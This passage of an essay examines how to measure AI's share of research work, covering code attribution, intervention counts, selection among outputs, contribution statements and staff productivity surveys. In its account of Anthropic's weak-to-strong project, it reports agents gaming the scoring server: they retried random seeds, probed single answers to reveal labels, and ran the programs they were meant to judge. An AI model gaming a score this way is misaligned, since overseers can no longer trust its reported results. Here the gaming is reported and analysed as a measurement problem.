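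The edit changes one character out of 15, a difference of about 7%. Elsewhere, the researcher lengthens a variable name, changing `n = len(docs)` to `document_count = len(docs)`. This inserts 13 characters in a line that is now 26 characters long, a difference of 50%, but has no effect on the experiment. Using edit distance with a 20% limit credits AI with the line that the researcher had to correct, but not with the line that was already right. Git AI's rule credits the person with both lines, so neither rule shows which edit mattered to the experiment.

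An auditor could check whether an edit mattered by undoing it and running the experiment again to see if the reported result changes. This would be far too expensive for every edited line, but a company could do it for a sample of its important results.

A looser limit on how much a merged line can differ from the logged one catches more edited lines but risks false matches. If an agent writes `train_loss = evaluate(model)` and a person types `test_loss = evaluate(model)` below it, the lines differ by 4 characters out of 28, or 14%. A 20% limit could then credit AI with the person's line.

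In the invented month, people kept 7,000 of the agent's lines unchanged and edited another 1,000. Suppose that 700 of the unchanged lines came from a chat window that kept no logs, and people changed 900 of the edited lines by less than 20%.

| Origin of the lines | Lines | Credited by exact matching | Credited with a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unchanged, in the logs | 6,300 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
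| AI, unchanged, from the unlogged chat | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| AI, then lightly edited | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| AI, then heavily edited | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Typed by people | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Produced by formatters and code generators | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,300 | 7,200 |

Exact matching gives an AI share of 63% and the looser rule gives 72%, both below the 80% that AI drafted. No limit, however loose, should recover the 700 lines from the chat window, because the logs contain nothing to compare them with.

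The count of unattributed lines is even less accurate. People typed 1,200 lines, but exact matching leaves 3,700 unattributed. A company that labelled those lines "human" would report about three times as much human typing as there was. The looser rule leaves 2,800, still more than twice the actual number.

As with tags, opposite errors can partly cancel. If the looser rule also credited AI with 300 of the typed lines, its share would rise to 75%, closer to the correct 80%.

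### What people change later

Code can still change after it is merged, so another way to judge AI's contribution is to measure how much of its code survives. Survival is the fraction of merged AI lines that remain unchanged after a fixed period, such as 90 days. Git can show which commit last changed each line, and an analyst can combine this with a record of authorship to count the AI lines that remain unchanged.

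Survival doesn't measure quality. A script that nobody has opened since the experiment ended survives in full, while useful code often changes because people keep building on it. Survival also doesn't show who made the changes. Suppose that 90 days after a team merges 1,000 AI-written lines, 700 are unchanged, agents have rewritten 250 and people have rewritten 50. Survival is 70%, but people replaced only 5% of the code. In one study of software maintenance that Horikawa and colleagues cite, people made most of the later changes to files that agents had generated. That may not hold at a company where agents also do the maintenance.

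Horikawa and colleagues also cite a study of Claude Code's pull requests in which 45.1% of the merged ones had further changes, including bug fixes and adjustments to fit the project's conventions. This is good evidence that people often use an agent's code as a draft. The percentage can't be converted into a share of lines, because a pull request counts as changed whether someone corrected a word or rewrote a file. For example, agents could have written 95% of a company's final code even if people revised nearly half of the agents' pull requests.

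Counting edits leaves out the time people spend reading and rejecting code. Robbes and colleagues describe a study of 21 programmers using an earlier generation of tools, who spent 22% of their time evaluating suggestions and 14% writing code. In a later trial with Cursor, developers accepted less than 44% of the AI's code and spent 9% of their time cleaning it up. These tools were much weaker than current agents, so the percentages are out of date, but an edit log would still not show the time spent evaluating code.

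People often ask the agent to change its code instead of editing it themselves. Khelifi, Ouni and Khemaja studied how developers intervene in agents' pull requests and found, according to Horikawa and colleagues, that guiding the agent and enforcing the project's conventions were each more common than editing the code directly. If a reviewer points out that a script uses the wrong test problems and the agent rewrites 60 lines in response, the logs show 60 AI-written lines and no human edits. If a team switched from fixing code by hand to writing review comments, its count of human edits would fall and its AI share would rise, even if people caught as many mistakes as before.

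## Attributing experiment designs and results when people prompt and select

The experiment on duplicate documents might produce a one-sentence finding, such as "removing duplicates raised arithmetic accuracy by two points". Matching text can't show who produced that finding, because an agent may have typed the sentence and all the experiment's code while a researcher thought of the question, rejected nine designs and noticed that the first runs were broken. To divide the credit, an auditor has to break the work into steps and find a record of each.

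| Step | In the example | Record that could show who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do duplicates hurt a small model's arithmetic? | Meeting notes, planning documents |
| Hypothesis | Repeated web pages crowd out worked sums | Notes, session transcripts |
| Design | What counts as a duplicate, which model to train, which problems to test it on | Session transcripts, design documents |
| Code | The filter | Commits, telemetry |
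| Launch | Starting the 40 runs | Run configurations, the account that started each run |
| Analysis | Comparing the runs that finished | Notebooks, scripts, session transcripts |
| Choice of what to report | Which runs appear in the write-up | The full list of runs, set against the write-up |
| Checking | Repeating the main run, reading the filter | Review comments, records of repeated runs |

A computing cluster records which account started each run, but agents often work through a researcher's account. In that case, all 40 runs in the invented month would appear under the researcher's name. Giving agents their own accounts would show which runs they launched, but not who chose the settings in the run configuration, the file that specifies what each run does. If a researcher lists 36 settings and tells the agent to run them all, the researcher has designed all 36 runs, even though the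 agent launched them.

It is better to report each step separately than to average them. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an open model for mathematics and search, scores AI's autonomy in each kind of task from 1 to 5. It rates AI at 4 for running experiments and deploying models but at 2 for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, so an average of 3 would describe neither kind of work accurately.

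Checking also needs its own row, because people sometimes treat having checked something as a reason to take credit for it. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a discussion of AI-assisted work in information theory, distinguishes verifying a step from supplying it. If an AI supplies a key step of a proof and the researchers verify it, the step still came from the AI. Similarly, a researcher who repeats the agent's main run deserves credit for checking the result but not for designing the run, even if the check was the most valuable work anyone did that week.

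### The same design after different prompts

Suppose an agent proposes to remove every document that shares 80% of its text with another, train a small model three times with the filter and three times without it, and compare accuracy on 1,000 arithmetic problems. The researcher might have typed only "Test whether duplicates in the training data hurt arithmetic," or a page that specified the 80% threshold, the model, the number of repeats and the test problems. The design is the same either way, but the agent made most of the choices in the first case and almost none in the second.

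An auditor can measure the difference by listing the choices in the final design and finding where each one first appears in the transcript. Of ten choices that matter, the one-line request might account for two (what to vary and what to measure) and the page for nine.

This method can misattribute work in both directions. People increasingly ask a chatbot to write their specifications, so a detailed prompt may be AI work. An agent may also copy a threshold from a script that a colleague wrote, which makes the choice look like the agent's own.

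A person may also specify something that the agent would have done anyway. The auditor can test for this by giving the agent the one-line request ten times. If the agent picks the 80% threshold in nine of the ten runs, specifying the threshold changed little, but if it never picks 80%, specifying the threshold was a contribution.

Even a well-developed idea can leave most of an experiment's design undecided. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the problem, research gap, motivation and method behind each of 152 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, and the agent wrote an experiment plan for each. A language model then checked each plan against a list of what the human researchers had done. The plans scored 0.36 on average, where 1 is a complete match. They scored highest on the experiment's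 objectives (0.52) and lowest on its set-up (0.31).

A low score doesn't mean the plan was bad, since there may be several good ways to test an idea. Si and colleagues also chose an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make sure it hadn't seen the papers. But the result is a reason not to credit a researcher with a whole design just because the idea was theirs, since someone still had to choose the datasets, comparisons and measurements.

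### Counting interventions

A prompt covers only the start of a task. A company can measure what people do afterwards by counting interventions, the points at which a person corrects or redirects the agent, or takes over from it.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over the previous six months, more than half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, and an agent might finish a six-hour human task in twenty minutes. Fortune (2026) described the hours as the time the agents took, which makes the finding sound like a measure of how long agents can work before they need help.

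OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents finish a task alone. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 60, 35 of them after an intervention. Interventions occurred in 58% of the successes. The agents completed the other 25 tasks alone, which is 42% of the successes but only 25% of all tasks.

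Anthropic's automated judge, by contrast, counts a session as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. By that standard, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026. In the invented batch of 100 tasks, OpenAI's definition gives a success rate of 60% and Anthropic's gives 25%, so differences between the two companies' published rates would mostly reflect their different definitions.

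A count of interventions also treats "carry on" and "you are testing the wrong hypothesis" as equal, and it falls if people stop checking the agent's work. It leaves out the original prompt, so a researcher who specifies everything in advance appears to give the agent more freedom than one who starts vaguely and corrects as needed. It also leaves out decisions people make between sessions, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. If a researcher starts five agents on the same problem and keeps the best answer, the count may be zero even though the researcher's choice determined the result.

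One remedy is to record what the interventions changed. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a tool that turns the transcript of a finished project into a short report. It numbers the turns that have content and quotes the person word for word, so readers can check the report against the transcript. It also lists each point where the research changed direction, with the person's contributions beside the AI's. The report includes counts of the turns, with a warning that they don't measure authorship.

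The counts seem most useful for spotting changes to investigate. A fall in the intervention rate from 60% to 40% is worth explaining, but it doesn't necessarily mean that agents have taken over a fifth of the research.

### What choosing among outputs adds

In the hypothetical month, the agent proposed 12 designs and a researcher chose 3. The researcher wrote none of the designs, but the experiments would have been different without that choice.

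There are 220 ways to choose 3 designs out of 12, so the choice could have contributed at most log₂(220), or about 7.8, bits of information. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.

The researcher supplies all 7.8 bits only if every set of three was equally likely beforehand. Suppose instead that the agent recommends three designs and the researcher accepts them 80% of the time, otherwise choosing any other set at random. The researcher's decision then carries an average of

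0.8 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(219 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 2.3 bits

So the auditor needs to know whether the agent ranked its proposals, as well as how many there were.

The number of bits in a choice doesn't measure its importance. Picking three colours out of 12 for a chart also takes up to 7.8 bits, while deciding whether to trust a suspicious result takes at most one. In the earlier example where a script tested the model on its training problems, the researcher chose between only two parts of the data, which took at most one bit, but that choice made the experiment valid. Drawing three designs at random would also select one set in 220, but it wouldn't improve the research.

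A second calculation estimates how much better the chosen outputs are. If the quality of an agent's outputs follows a normal distribution and someone ranks them perfectly, the best of ten will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, on average. If the person's ratings are imperfect, as real ratings are, and have a correlation of r with true quality, the gain is r times as large.

| Outputs to choose from | Bits needed to pick one | Average gain with perfect ranking | Average gain if r = 0.5 |
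|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.28 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Suppose an agent's training methods reach an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best of ten would average about 56%, and a researcher with r = 0.5 would choose one averaging about 53%. Increasing the number of outputs from 10 to 100 adds less than one standard deviation, even with perfect ranking. A person who can tell good designs from bad ones may therefore add more than an agent that produces ten times as many designs.

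The gain from selection depends on both the person's judgment and the variation among the agent's designs. If all ten designs were equally good, choosing among them would add nothing, and if they varied but nobody judged them, a design picked at random would be only average in expectation. The credit therefore has to be split by some convention, such as the Shapley value. The gain also shrinks when the designs are nearly identical. If three quarters of the variance in quality comes from something all ten designs share, the best will on average be only 0.77 standard deviations above the mean.

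Si and colleagues also asked the agent to generate research ideas from a paper's references and a general direction, and scored how closely each idea matched the one the human researchers had pursued. The average score was 0.15 across all the ideas, but 0.29 for the best idea per paper. They found the best idea by comparing the agent's ideas with the published one, which no researcher could do at the start of a project. The 0.15 is therefore a fairer description of what the agent produces by itself, because the 0.29 depends on a selector who already knows the published idea.

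### Attempts that go unreported

People choose among finished results as well as designs, and they usually publish only what worked. Readers who see only the successes will think the agent needs less help than it does.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, avoided this by publishing their failures. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that a website listed as unsolved. After checking its own work, Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could definitively mark 200 of these as right or wrong.

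| Outcome | Number | Share of the 200 graded answers | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| Correct and addressing the intended question | 13 | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| New solution to all or part of a problem | 4 | 2.0% | 0.6% |

Fifty of the technically correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős plainly hadn't meant. Nine of the 13 good answers turned out to be for problems already solved in the literature.

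Someone who read only about the four new solutions would correctly learn that Aletheia found them without help, but not that a team of mathematicians had spent weeks sorting through the rest. Models have improved a lot since (Feng and colleagues say their own was substantially stronger within two months), but a better success rate doesn't remove the need to report the attempts.

Selecting which experiments to report can also distort a figure for how often agents work alone. Suppose a company gives agents 50 experiments. Ten succeed without help, ten succeed after people step in, and people abandon the other 30. If the company counts only the 20 successes it reports, agents completed 50% of the experiments alone, compared with 20% of all the experiments it started. The company could raise the 50% figure by giving up sooner on experiments that need help.

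The denominator should therefore be everything the agents attempted. Automated research makes this easier to count, because the logs include failures by default. Human researchers rarely keep such complete records. Comparing an agent's full log with a person's published papers would be unfair to the agent, because the papers leave out the person's failures.

### Nine agents and a problem that people chose

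Anthropic published a project in April 2026 that is a good test of stage-by-stage credit, because the division of labour is unusually clear. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means using a weak AI model to train a stronger one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The project measured success by the performance gap recovered:

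Gap recovered = (strong model's score after weak supervision − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score after training on correct answers − weak model's score)

If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct answers, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a dataset of chat responses. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% after working in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000.

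The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment, wrote the code, ran it, analysed the results and decided what to try next. People chose the problem, the two models and the scoring method. They also built the datasets, supplied the code for the existing methods and gave each agent a starting direction.

The agents' starting directions help show how much credit prompts deserve. The directions were deliberately vague. One, for example, suggested that an agent use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still recovered almost three times as much as the two researchers, or a little below 69%. A few words per agent therefore added at least 28 percentage points, if that one comparison is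 typical.

In preliminary runs, the agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow, and much worse when they started from a list of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance. An auditor who measured people's contribution by the length of their prompts would have given the most credit for that list, even though it hurt the agents' performance more than the workflow did.

Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful role that people played. This seems to understate their part in the scoring, because people had to detect and disqualify gamed entries before anyone could trust the agents' scores. The agents could submit as many answers as they liked, and some used the scoring server to game the test. They trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. They also changed single answers to see whether the score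 went up, which revealed the correct labels. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the results. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks.

Because submissions were unlimited, the 97% is also a selected result, the best of many attempts on one test. Tests on new material are more informative. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second method that people tried recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. When people adapted one of the leading methods to Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

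These weaker results affect how valuable the discoveries were, but the discoveries are still the agents', since the agents designed the experiments whether or not the methods work elsewhere. The two headline percentages don't measure credit either. The people and the agents made separate attempts at the problem, so the 81% obtained by dividing 97 by the sum of 97 and 23 isn't the agents' share of any joint result.

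The comparison with people also depends on the conditions each group worked under. In a later Anthropic study on reducing undesirable behaviour in models, automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance on deception, against 20% for human researchers. The humans had up to eight hours to devise a method and, unlike the automated researchers, couldn't revise it after seeing its score. Some of the difference therefore comes from trying many times and keeping the best result, which would have helped the humans too.

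Anthropic says it chose the weak-to-strong problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, with one objective score to improve. Much research has no such score, so people have to judge each result as it arrives, and far more of the credit depends on selection.

### Whether the model would have chosen a better next step

The other Anthropic study concerns decisions made during a project. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the session back. It showed various models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

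The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 won 64%. With 129 moments, the margin of error on the 64% is about 8 percentage points either way.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so the result doesn't show that the model makes better research decisions than the researchers. Anthropic itself says that the comparison isn't like-for-like. When it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This also gives some reassurance about the judge, since a judge that simply preferred AI suggestions would have favoured them in both sets.

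The overall rate depends on how common the two kinds of moment are. If s is the fraction of moments at which the researcher chose well, and every moment is of one kind or the other:

Model's overall win rate = 0.64 × (1 − s) + 0.20 × s

If researchers chose well in half of the moments and poorly in the other half, the model would win 42% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if researchers chose well in fewer than about 32% of moments. These figures are rough because the 20% covers several models rather than the best one, and many real decisions are neither strong nor poor. Anthropic hasn't published how often each kind of decision occurs, so the study can't show whether the model or the researchers would win more often in ordinary work.

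The study is better evidence of progress, because the later models faced the same difficult moments as the earlier ones. It has a different limit for attribution, because nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The researchers made the decisions, good and bad, and the models started from whatever the researcher and Claude had worked out before the detour. A model that could have chosen better doesn't get credit for a choice it didn't make, but its suggestion is useful evidence of how much the research depends on having a person there.

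### Contribution statements already in use

Scientific journals often ask authors to report who did what using a standard list of roles called CRediT. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) points out that the list was meant for people. For example, the list has a role for writing but no way to show that an AI drafted a section and a person revised it.

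Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025 for papers with AI systems as their main authors, required the human co-authors to grade four stages of the work: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. An A meant that people did at least 95% of the stage, a B that they did 50–95%, a C that AI did 50–95%, and a D that AI did at least 95%.

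Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, found that 23.3% of the 253 complete submissions had a D for all four stages, compared with 14.9% of the accepted papers. They suggest that better work tended to involve people more. The evidence for this is thin, because 14.9% is only about seven papers. If acceptance were unrelated to the grades, about 11 accepted papers would have had all Ds, and chance could easily explain a difference of four. A clearer pattern is that people contributed more to hypotheses and designs than to analysis and writing.

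The form doesn't define what its percentages measure, and authors answered it inconsistently. In *LECTOR* (2025), a paper on scheduling vocabulary practice, people provided the research direction and some starting papers, and the hypothesis stage got a C. The experiments and the analysis each got a D although people had reviewed both, so reviewing evidently counted for less than 5% of the work.

*Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) has an A for data analysis, which should mean that people did nearly all of it, but according to the explanation underneath, AI did all of it independently. The letters for the other stages don't match their explanations either, so someone may have read the scale backwards. Any total based on the letters would count this paper as mostly human work. According to the explanation for the hypothesis stage, a person approved or rejected the AI's ideas "rather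 than directly contributing conceptual development". This doesn't count selection as a contribution, though it may have determined what the paper was about.

Feng and colleagues propose a simpler scale for mathematics. H means the main ideas are human, C means people and AI both made essential contributions, and A means AI generated the core of the mathematics without essential human help. A separate scale from 0 to 4 rates the result's significance, so that readers don't mistake an easy problem solved by AI alone for a major advance. Under this scheme, one of Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems is an A1, and a paper it generated on arithmetic geometry is an A2.

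Three levels of autonomy leave less to argue about than percentages, but some of the resulting ratings are surprising. A result is still rated H if a conversation with an AI led the mathematician to the key idea, even if nobody would have found it otherwise. Posing the question and selecting the answer don't count against an A rating. All four new Erdős solutions are rated A, although people picked them out of 212 candidates.

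Feng and colleagues also suggest publishing an interaction card, which lists in order what the person asked, what the AI returned and what the person did next, with a link to the full prompts and outputs. The card for one paper shows that Aletheia outlined a proof and two mathematicians worked out the details, reversing the usual roles. Readers can learn far more about the collaboration from a card like this than from the letter C alone. It would be even more useful if it included the number of failed attempts.

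Numbered levels need care because the numbers aren't standard. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using agents in mathematics and machine learning, Level 4 is the highest, and the researcher still supplies an idea and a plan and occasionally corrects the agent's course. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a Level 4 system generates its own hypotheses and questions within a broad field that people have defined, and there is also a Level 5.

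Statements in authors' own words can be vaguer than any of these scales. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) examined the AI-use statements of 160 papers and sorted 159 of them by the largest role AI had played. In 24 of the papers, AI had done research work largely on its own. Other statements mentioned only "research development" or "data generation", without specifying which tasks the AI did. "Assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting the grammar or helping with the research itself.

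A short statement for the invented month could still be specific. It would record that a researcher chose the question and the test problems, and picked 3 designs from 12 that an agent had proposed, unranked, from a one-paragraph prompt. It would also record that the agent launched 36 of the 40 runs, give the number of runs in the write-up, and name whoever repeated the main one. The Agents4Science form would reduce all the design information to one letter, which would be a D if the researcher treated choosing the 3 designs as mere approval.

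## Asking researchers how much of the work AI did

A company can also ask its researchers how much of the work AI did. Their answers can cover things that no log records, such as a decision made at a whiteboard, and a survey is easy enough to repeat with every new model. But researchers have to answer from memory, and rewording the question slightly can change what they estimate.

### Four questions with different answers

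Surveys of AI use cover at least four quantities: the share of work in which people use AI, the share that AI does, the share that people hand over to AI without checking, and the gain in output. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Models were much weaker then, so the answers are now mainly useful for comparing the questions.

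| What staff estimated | Answer | As a share of all their work |
|---|---|---|
| Work in which they use Claude | 59% on average | 59% |
| Gain in output from Claude | 50% on average | 33% would be missing without Claude |
| Claude-assisted work that they wouldn't otherwise have done | 27% | 16% |
| Work they can "fully delegate" to Claude | 0–20%, for more than half of them | At most 20%, for that group |

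The last column converts the answers to a common scale. Someone who produces 150 units of work with Claude and 100 without it would lose 50 of the 150, or 33%, if they stopped using it. The 16% is 27% of 59%.

None of these figures measures the share of the work that Claude did. The 59% is at best an upper limit, because it includes tasks in which Claude only explained code. The 33% measures only what would be missing without Claude. It is about twice the 16%, possibly because staff would have done some of the missing work later.

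Anthropic notes that some respondents to the delegation question may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, while others allowed for light oversight. Staff also estimated what they *could* delegate, which may be more than they actually delegated.

### What the fourfold gain means

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff on Slack about Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model. It asked them how much more they had produced in the past week than they would have without any AI model, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much output.

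The options were 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10 and at least 20 times, so nobody could choose 4. The median of 130 answers could be 4 only if exactly half the staff chose 3 or less and half chose 5 or more. In its April 2026 system card for the model, Anthropic instead reports a geometric mean (a kind of average suited to multiples) of about 4, which seems the more likely origin of the number.

If AI increased output fourfold, 75% of that output would be missing without it. Like the 33% from the earlier survey, this figure isn't AI's share of the research.

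Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or possible biases. It also cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still considers the overall claim plausible because many of its technical staff seem to be doing their core work several times faster.

The main complaint in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026, is that nobody outside the company could tell what the fourfold figure meant. The post distinguishes four things that a respondent might have in mind:

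- how much faster everyone would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, to make up for losing AI
- how many times larger the company would have to be to make up for losing AI
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
- what fraction of the work AI does

The share of code that AI writes can differ widely from how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose a researcher used to spend four hours of an eight-hour day writing code. An agent now writes 90% of the code, so the researcher spends 24 minutes writing the rest and an hour checking the agent's part. With the other four hours unchanged, the same day's work takes 5.4 hours instead of 8, a speedup of about 1.5 times.

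On the first definition, the author guessed, with low confidence, about 1.55 times for Anthropic. The author also thought well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4, but offered no survey to support this.

How much AI speeds up its own progress depends on how large the productivity gain really is. The author estimated that a true fourfold gain would speed up AI progress by about 1.75 times, and that a gain of about 5.3 times would double its speed. Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed would require a gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what its staff reported. Some of this disagreement is about how much progress depends on computing power, but Redwood Research suspects the two sides may also mean different things by "productivity".

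### When developers' estimates met a stopwatch

The best-known test of such estimates is METR's early 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer on average with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

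The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown no longer applies. The size of the error may not apply to today's researchers either, but the trial shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI saves them any time at all. The participants were estimating speed, so subtracting 40 points from a reported AI share would be a mistake. A developer who misjudges the time saved may still know that an agent wrote most of the code.

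METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, AI reduced the time needed by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have slowed either group slightly.

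METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

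Agents also made the timing less reliable. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The missing tasks and developers are probably the ones for which AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimates are too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to account for them using assumptions that deliberately favoured large gains, and still found a speed-up of only about 20%. That result depends on guesses about people and tasks that METR never observed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest a material speed-up. This is a stronger claim than the intervals justify, although METR also has evidence from its conversations with the developers.

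Evidence about credit is scarcer. In the first weeks that staff used Mythos Preview, several people claimed it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than claimed or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These first impressions gave AI too much credit, but Anthropic followed up only on claims in AI's favour, so it would not have found cases where people had given AI too little.

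### Consistent answers that may still be wrong

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, software engineers and academics. It asked separately about speed and about the work's value to the respondents, their teams or their leaders. These can differ, since a researcher might build an interactive chart ten times faster with AI even though the project barely needs one.

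The median speedup was 3x. METR measured value with three questions, whose medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. The first asked how many months it would have taken to deliver last month's value without AI. The second asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire. The third asked for a fraction of the value. METR designed the third question so that someone who answered "two months" to the first should answer "one half", but the two sets of answers differed noticeably.

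For these multiples, the share of output that would be missing without AI is 29% for a gain of 1.4, 50% for a gain of 2, and 67% for a gain of 3. A company could therefore more than double its figure by asking a different question, even if nobody changed how they worked.

METR removed ten respondents whose answers were too inconsistent. By far the most common fault in the data was that the shares of working time respondents gave for different activities added up to at least 150%. People asked to divide a month's work between themselves and AI may make the same mistake. A form that requires the shares to add up to 100% would prevent this, though the shares could still be wrong.

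Consistent answers are also weak evidence of accuracy, since a person can repeat the same mistaken belief in each one. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work made with AI for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### A survey with "under 50%" as its lowest answer

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, criticizes a different Anthropic survey from the poll of 130. Sixteen employees judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic used their answers as its main evidence that the risk from automated research was very low.

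The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer. METR called this a significant issue, and also doubted that staff could give well-calibrated answers about how AI affects their work.

METR rated three other problems as minor. The first was the small sample. Even if none of 16 randomly chosen employees holds a view, up to about a fifth of the whole staff could hold it. The second was the framing. Anthropic told respondents that the survey would help rule a high capability level in or out, and asked in the key table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The third was that Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but people may be more willing to give a reassuring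 answer to a colleague than on a form.

One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

A survey of AI's share of the work could have the same faults. If the options are "under 50%", "50–90%" and "over 90%", AI's share could rise from 55% to 85% without changing anyone's answer.

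### Which way each error pushes

| Source of error | Likely effect on a reported AI share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging time and effort | Too high, if people work out AI's share from the time they think it saved | Measured for speed, but not for shares |
| Forgetting small prompts | Too low | Plausible only |
| Pride, or pressure to show AI use | Too high | Plausible only |
| Questions that suggest AI can't do much | Too low | Plausible only |
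| Work that people wouldn't have done without AI | Too high as a share of the work that was needed | Estimated in two small studies |
| Enthusiasts being more likely to answer | Too high | Heavy users report larger gains, but nobody has measured who stays silent |

A researcher who asks a chatbot six quick questions during the day may remember only the long session in which an agent wrote a filter. Forgetting the questions could noticeably lower the share of tasks reported as using AI, but have little effect on the reported share of code written by AI.

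Researchers may feel pressure to overstate or understate AI's share of the work. The answers to Anthropic's 2025 survey weren't anonymous, and Anthropic warns that staff may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product. A researcher who takes pride in a design might play down the agent's part in it. In METR's own survey, its staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about its earlier trial and corrected for overconfidence, but they may have overcorrected or may do a different kind of work.

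A survey can either include or exclude additional work that AI does, as long as it makes clear which. Suppose a team needs work that would take a person 100 hours, and AI does half of it. AI then builds dashboards that would have taken a person another 50 hours. AI's share is 67% (100 of 150 hours) if the dashboards count and 50% if they don't.

The amount of work that wouldn't have existed without AI can be large. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), one employee judged that 3.5 of 8 pull requests, which made up about 47% of the estimated working time, were work of this kind. The 27% figure from Anthropic's staff comes from more people, but they were summing up all their work from memory.

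Selection can bias surveys and trials in opposite directions. People who are excited about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, which would raise the survey's average. In METR's trial, the keenest users stayed away because taking part meant giving up AI for some tasks, and their absence lowered the trial's average. A survey and a trial could therefore agree by coincidence.

Response rates show how much room there is for this error. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took its survey. For its 2025 survey, Anthropic got 68 responses from posts on Slack and another 64 from the 207 people it messaged directly, or 31% of them. A company could learn more about the error by comparing the tool logs of staff who answered with those of staff who didn't.

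### Five researchers and a median of 80%

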